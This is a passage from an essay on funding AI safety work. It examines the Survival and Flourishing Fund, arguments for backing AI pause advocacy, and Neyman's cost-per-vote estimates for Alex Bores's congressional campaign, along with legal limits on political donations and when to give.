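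The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller. It allocated $34.3 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). For 2026, it estimated $20–40 million across all causes. Its 2025 policy grants included $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Policy Institute*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and twelve assessors recommended where to give it. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of them, including Mowshowitz and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The funders' priorities guide the assessors but don't bind them, so how the fund treats delay depends partly on who the assessors are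 that year.

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 calling on AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

### The case from neglect

Dickens makes delay an explicit aim of his giving. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), he was most optimistic about campaigning for regulation to pause or slow AI, because he thought alignment research was disturbingly likely to come too late. He gave to PauseAI groups. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he was a bit more confident that a moratorium on frontier AI would be best.

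Dickens makes his fullest argument in a review of the field that the research group Rethink Priorities commissioned. He prefers policy advocacy to technical research mainly because advocacy gets less money. By the review's quick estimate, work on getting safety measures adopted receives less than a tenth as much funding as research. He also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate.

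This compares budgets and doesn't estimate how much delay a grant produces. The diminishing returns in Cook's model give some idea of what the comparison implies. With an exponent of 0.3 for both kinds of work, an extra dollar achieves about five times as much (10^0.7) in a field with a tenth of the money. Advocacy is then the better grant unless it would be less than a fifth as productive as research on an equal budget.

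Good regulation might well be hard to get, judging by Kang's results on lobbying. Dickens is more hopeful because SB 1047 came so close to becoming law. He also thinks researchers know enough about alignment to see that they are nowhere near solving it, while the difficulty of getting good regulation is less clear. But neither approach has worked yet, since alignment is unsolved and nobody has passed a law that limits frontier development.

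He takes seriously the worry that advocacy backfires. His review of research on protests found that peaceful ones increased public support, and he infers, without direct evidence, that milder advocacy is unlikely to do harm. He admits that some people he respects disagree and that he doesn't understand why. In a brief look at historical examples, he found that weak regulation led to strong regulation more often than not. If AI follows that pattern, the state disclosure laws may be worth more than their current requirements alone.

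### One candidate, line by line

The most detailed public estimate of what a donation for influence achieves is about a single election. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, urged readers to give on 20 October, the day Bores announced his campaign. He estimated that $85,000 given that day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point:

1. Bores has a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.
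2. One more vote costs $300 in advertising, so 1,000 votes cost $300,000. That buys a 1.6-point higher chance of winning, or one point for about $190,000.
3. Money on the first day is worth 2.5 times as much as later money, because a strong start attracts endorsements. The cost falls to $75,000.
4. A rich campaign may provoke more attacks from the industry, which makes donations about 10% less effective. The cost rises to about $85,000.

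Neyman got the first figure by assuming that the winner's margin could be anything from 0 to 30 points, then adjusting the result with a slightly better model. He had no good source for the second, so he started with $100 a vote, based on intuition and numbers experts mention casually, and tripled it because Manhattan is expensive.

In Dickens's *Epistemic spot check*, the cost of a vote is by far the most important input. Dickens thought Neyman's figure was reasonable, but his own 50% interval spanned a factor of ten. His interval for the cost of one percentage point ran from $36,000 to $380,000, compared with Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000. He thought the best way to improve the estimate was to spend another 5–10 hours researching the cost of a vote.

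Neyman revised the numbers two months before the primary, in Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026). The last two figures in the April column follow from his adjustments:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bores wins | 20% | 30% | He lost |
| Cost of one more vote | $300 | $700 | Unknown |
| Chance of losing by under 1,000 votes | 1.6% | about 2.4% | He lost by about 5,000 |
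| Cost of one more percentage point | $85,000 | about $300,000 | Unknown |

The cost more than tripled because donations no longer served as an early show of strength and because so much other money had entered the race. The closer contest offset only part of these effects.

One defeat doesn't show whether 1.6% was right, since Neyman expected Bores to lose. But the race casts doubt on the estimated cost of a vote. The Information puts the margin at 5,000 votes, which implies a turnout of roughly 120,000 and about 43,000 votes for Bores. At $300 each, the $19 million that outside groups spent on his side would have bought 63,000 votes, more than he received. At $700, it would have bought 27,000. Leading the Future's $8 million against Bores and Michael Bloomberg's spending on Lasher could have hidden some of the effect, but the last few million dollars probably bought votes at well over $700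 each. That doesn't make the October donations a mistake, because they came before nearly all of this spending.

Neyman's allowance for attacks was also inaccurate. He guessed that the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, would spend about $2 million if it entered the race because of Bores's fundraising, but it eventually spent four times that. By April, though, he thought the attacks had raised Bores's chances by getting him favourable press coverage, so he may have been wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

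### From a seat to a safer world

The second half of Neyman's calculation is about what a win would be worth. He thought that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower existential risk by 5 percentage points. He attributed 10% of the government's importance for AI to Congress, guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and doubled the result because Bores might later hold a higher office:

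*5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000*

I think the 2% is the weakest number in the estimate. Each member is one of 535, or about 0.2% of Congress, so Neyman assumed Bores would matter roughly ten times as much on AI as the average member. His reasons were that Bores knew the subject and might have been the only member to make AI safety his first priority. But if the true figure is 0.2%, the benefit falls to 1 in 50,000, and more research on the cost of advertising wouldn't reveal that error.

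At $85,000 per percentage point of win probability, a certain win is worth $8.5 million by this method. It removes 0.02 percentage points of risk, so removing one full point costs $425 million. In the last section's example, where the chance of success rises by 2 points a year, a year's delay gains 1.6 points after discounting, so gaining one point takes 7.5 months of delay. Neyman's estimate is therefore equivalent to buying delay at about $57 million a month, close to the $50 million in our illustrative grant. With his April figure, the equivalent is about $200 million a month.

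Some donors have instead started from what delay is worth. A comment on *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* discusses a willingness to pay $0.5 billion to postpone misaligned AI by one day. The commenter points out that donors with many such opportunities would run out of money and have to demand a lower price. At $0.5 billion a day, Coefficient Giving's entire AI safety budget for 2026 would buy about two days, so donors can't decide what price to accept from the value of delay alone.

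### Money that can't move freely

Spending models have a single fund that can pay for anything, but US law limits what each type of organization can spend money on. Charities may publish policy research and lobby within limits, but may not support or oppose candidates. Private foundations face stricter rules on lobbying. Other non-profits can lobby freely, but donors can't deduct their gifts from taxable income. A donor who puts shares into a charity to save tax can't later spend that money on an election.

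Gifts to candidates have low limits. An individual could give Bores $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, and only citizens and permanent residents could give. At Neyman's October price, one donor giving the full $7,000 would have bought less than a tenth of a percentage point, so buying a whole point took at least 12 donors. Super PACs don't face these limits, but Neyman thought their money was about a quarter as effective as early donations.

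Under the limits, a donor's second $3,500 is for the general election, and a candidate who loses the primary has to return it. Until then, the money can still make the campaign look strong. Neyman put the chance of a refund at 80%, so he calculated that the second $3,500 did more good per dollar actually spent than the first.

Political donations are also public, which can prevent a donor from getting a government job. Neyman suggested that technical researchers multiply their chance of wanting such a job by the value they would have in it, as a fraction of Bores's value in Congress. He recommended giving $7,000 if the product was below 2%, or below 1% for governance researchers, who he thought would face more discrimination. Someone with a 10% chance of wanting a job and 3% of Bores's value scores 0.3%, well under either limit. But the people best placed to judge AI policy are often those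 who most want to work in government, so the rule advises some of the best-informed donors against giving.

Neyman guessed that volunteers would win one vote per 5 to 10 hours of phone calls and canvassing, and might win one per hour by talking to friends in the district. At $700 a vote, an hour of talking to friends would have been worth $700 to the campaign.

### Few places to put a billion dollars

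Large funders also have trouble finding people to fund. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It has responded by deciding faster and making larger grants. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and approved $10 million for a mathematician's AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation.

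Policy groups have received much smaller sums in the grants described above. The think tank's $11.5 million comes to less than $6 million a year. A funder that wanted to spend $200 million a year on grants of that size would need about 35 such organisations. Super PACs can spend that much far faster, but late advertising may achieve little. A funder that expects to want more policy work in 2028 probably has to pay for hiring and training before then.

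New wealth makes this more urgent. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) projects that the AI boom will bring $50 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending over the next few years. Much of it will go to other causes. For instance, in July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which funds global health programmes. Coefficient Giving also halved its funding threshold this year, from 2,000 to 1,000 times its benchmark, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. A funder lowers its threshold when it has more money than it can give away at the old one.

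Suppose a tenth of the larger sum goes to AI safety, and the field's yearly spending rises from $2 billion to $10 billion. With Cook's exponent of 0.3, the value of an extra dollar falls by a factor of 5^0.7, or about three. A donor who saves a dollar until then has to triple it to achieve as much as by giving it now. Coefficient Giving also says money today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

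Donors who hold shares in AI companies may not be able to act on this. In October 2026 Anthropic was still preparing to go public, so money from a listing would have come too late for most of the midterm campaign. The next congressional elections are in 2028, but campaigns start earlier. Bores started eight months before his primary, so a similar candidate with a June 2028 primary would start around October 2027. By Neyman's figures, a donor who gives on that first day does 2.5 times as much good per dollar as one who waits until the election year.

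Because the law limits direct donations to candidates, new wealth won't crowd out small political donors the way it might crowd out small research funders. A thousand newly rich employees could give a candidate at most $7 million directly, and another donor who gave $7,000 would still count as much as any of them.
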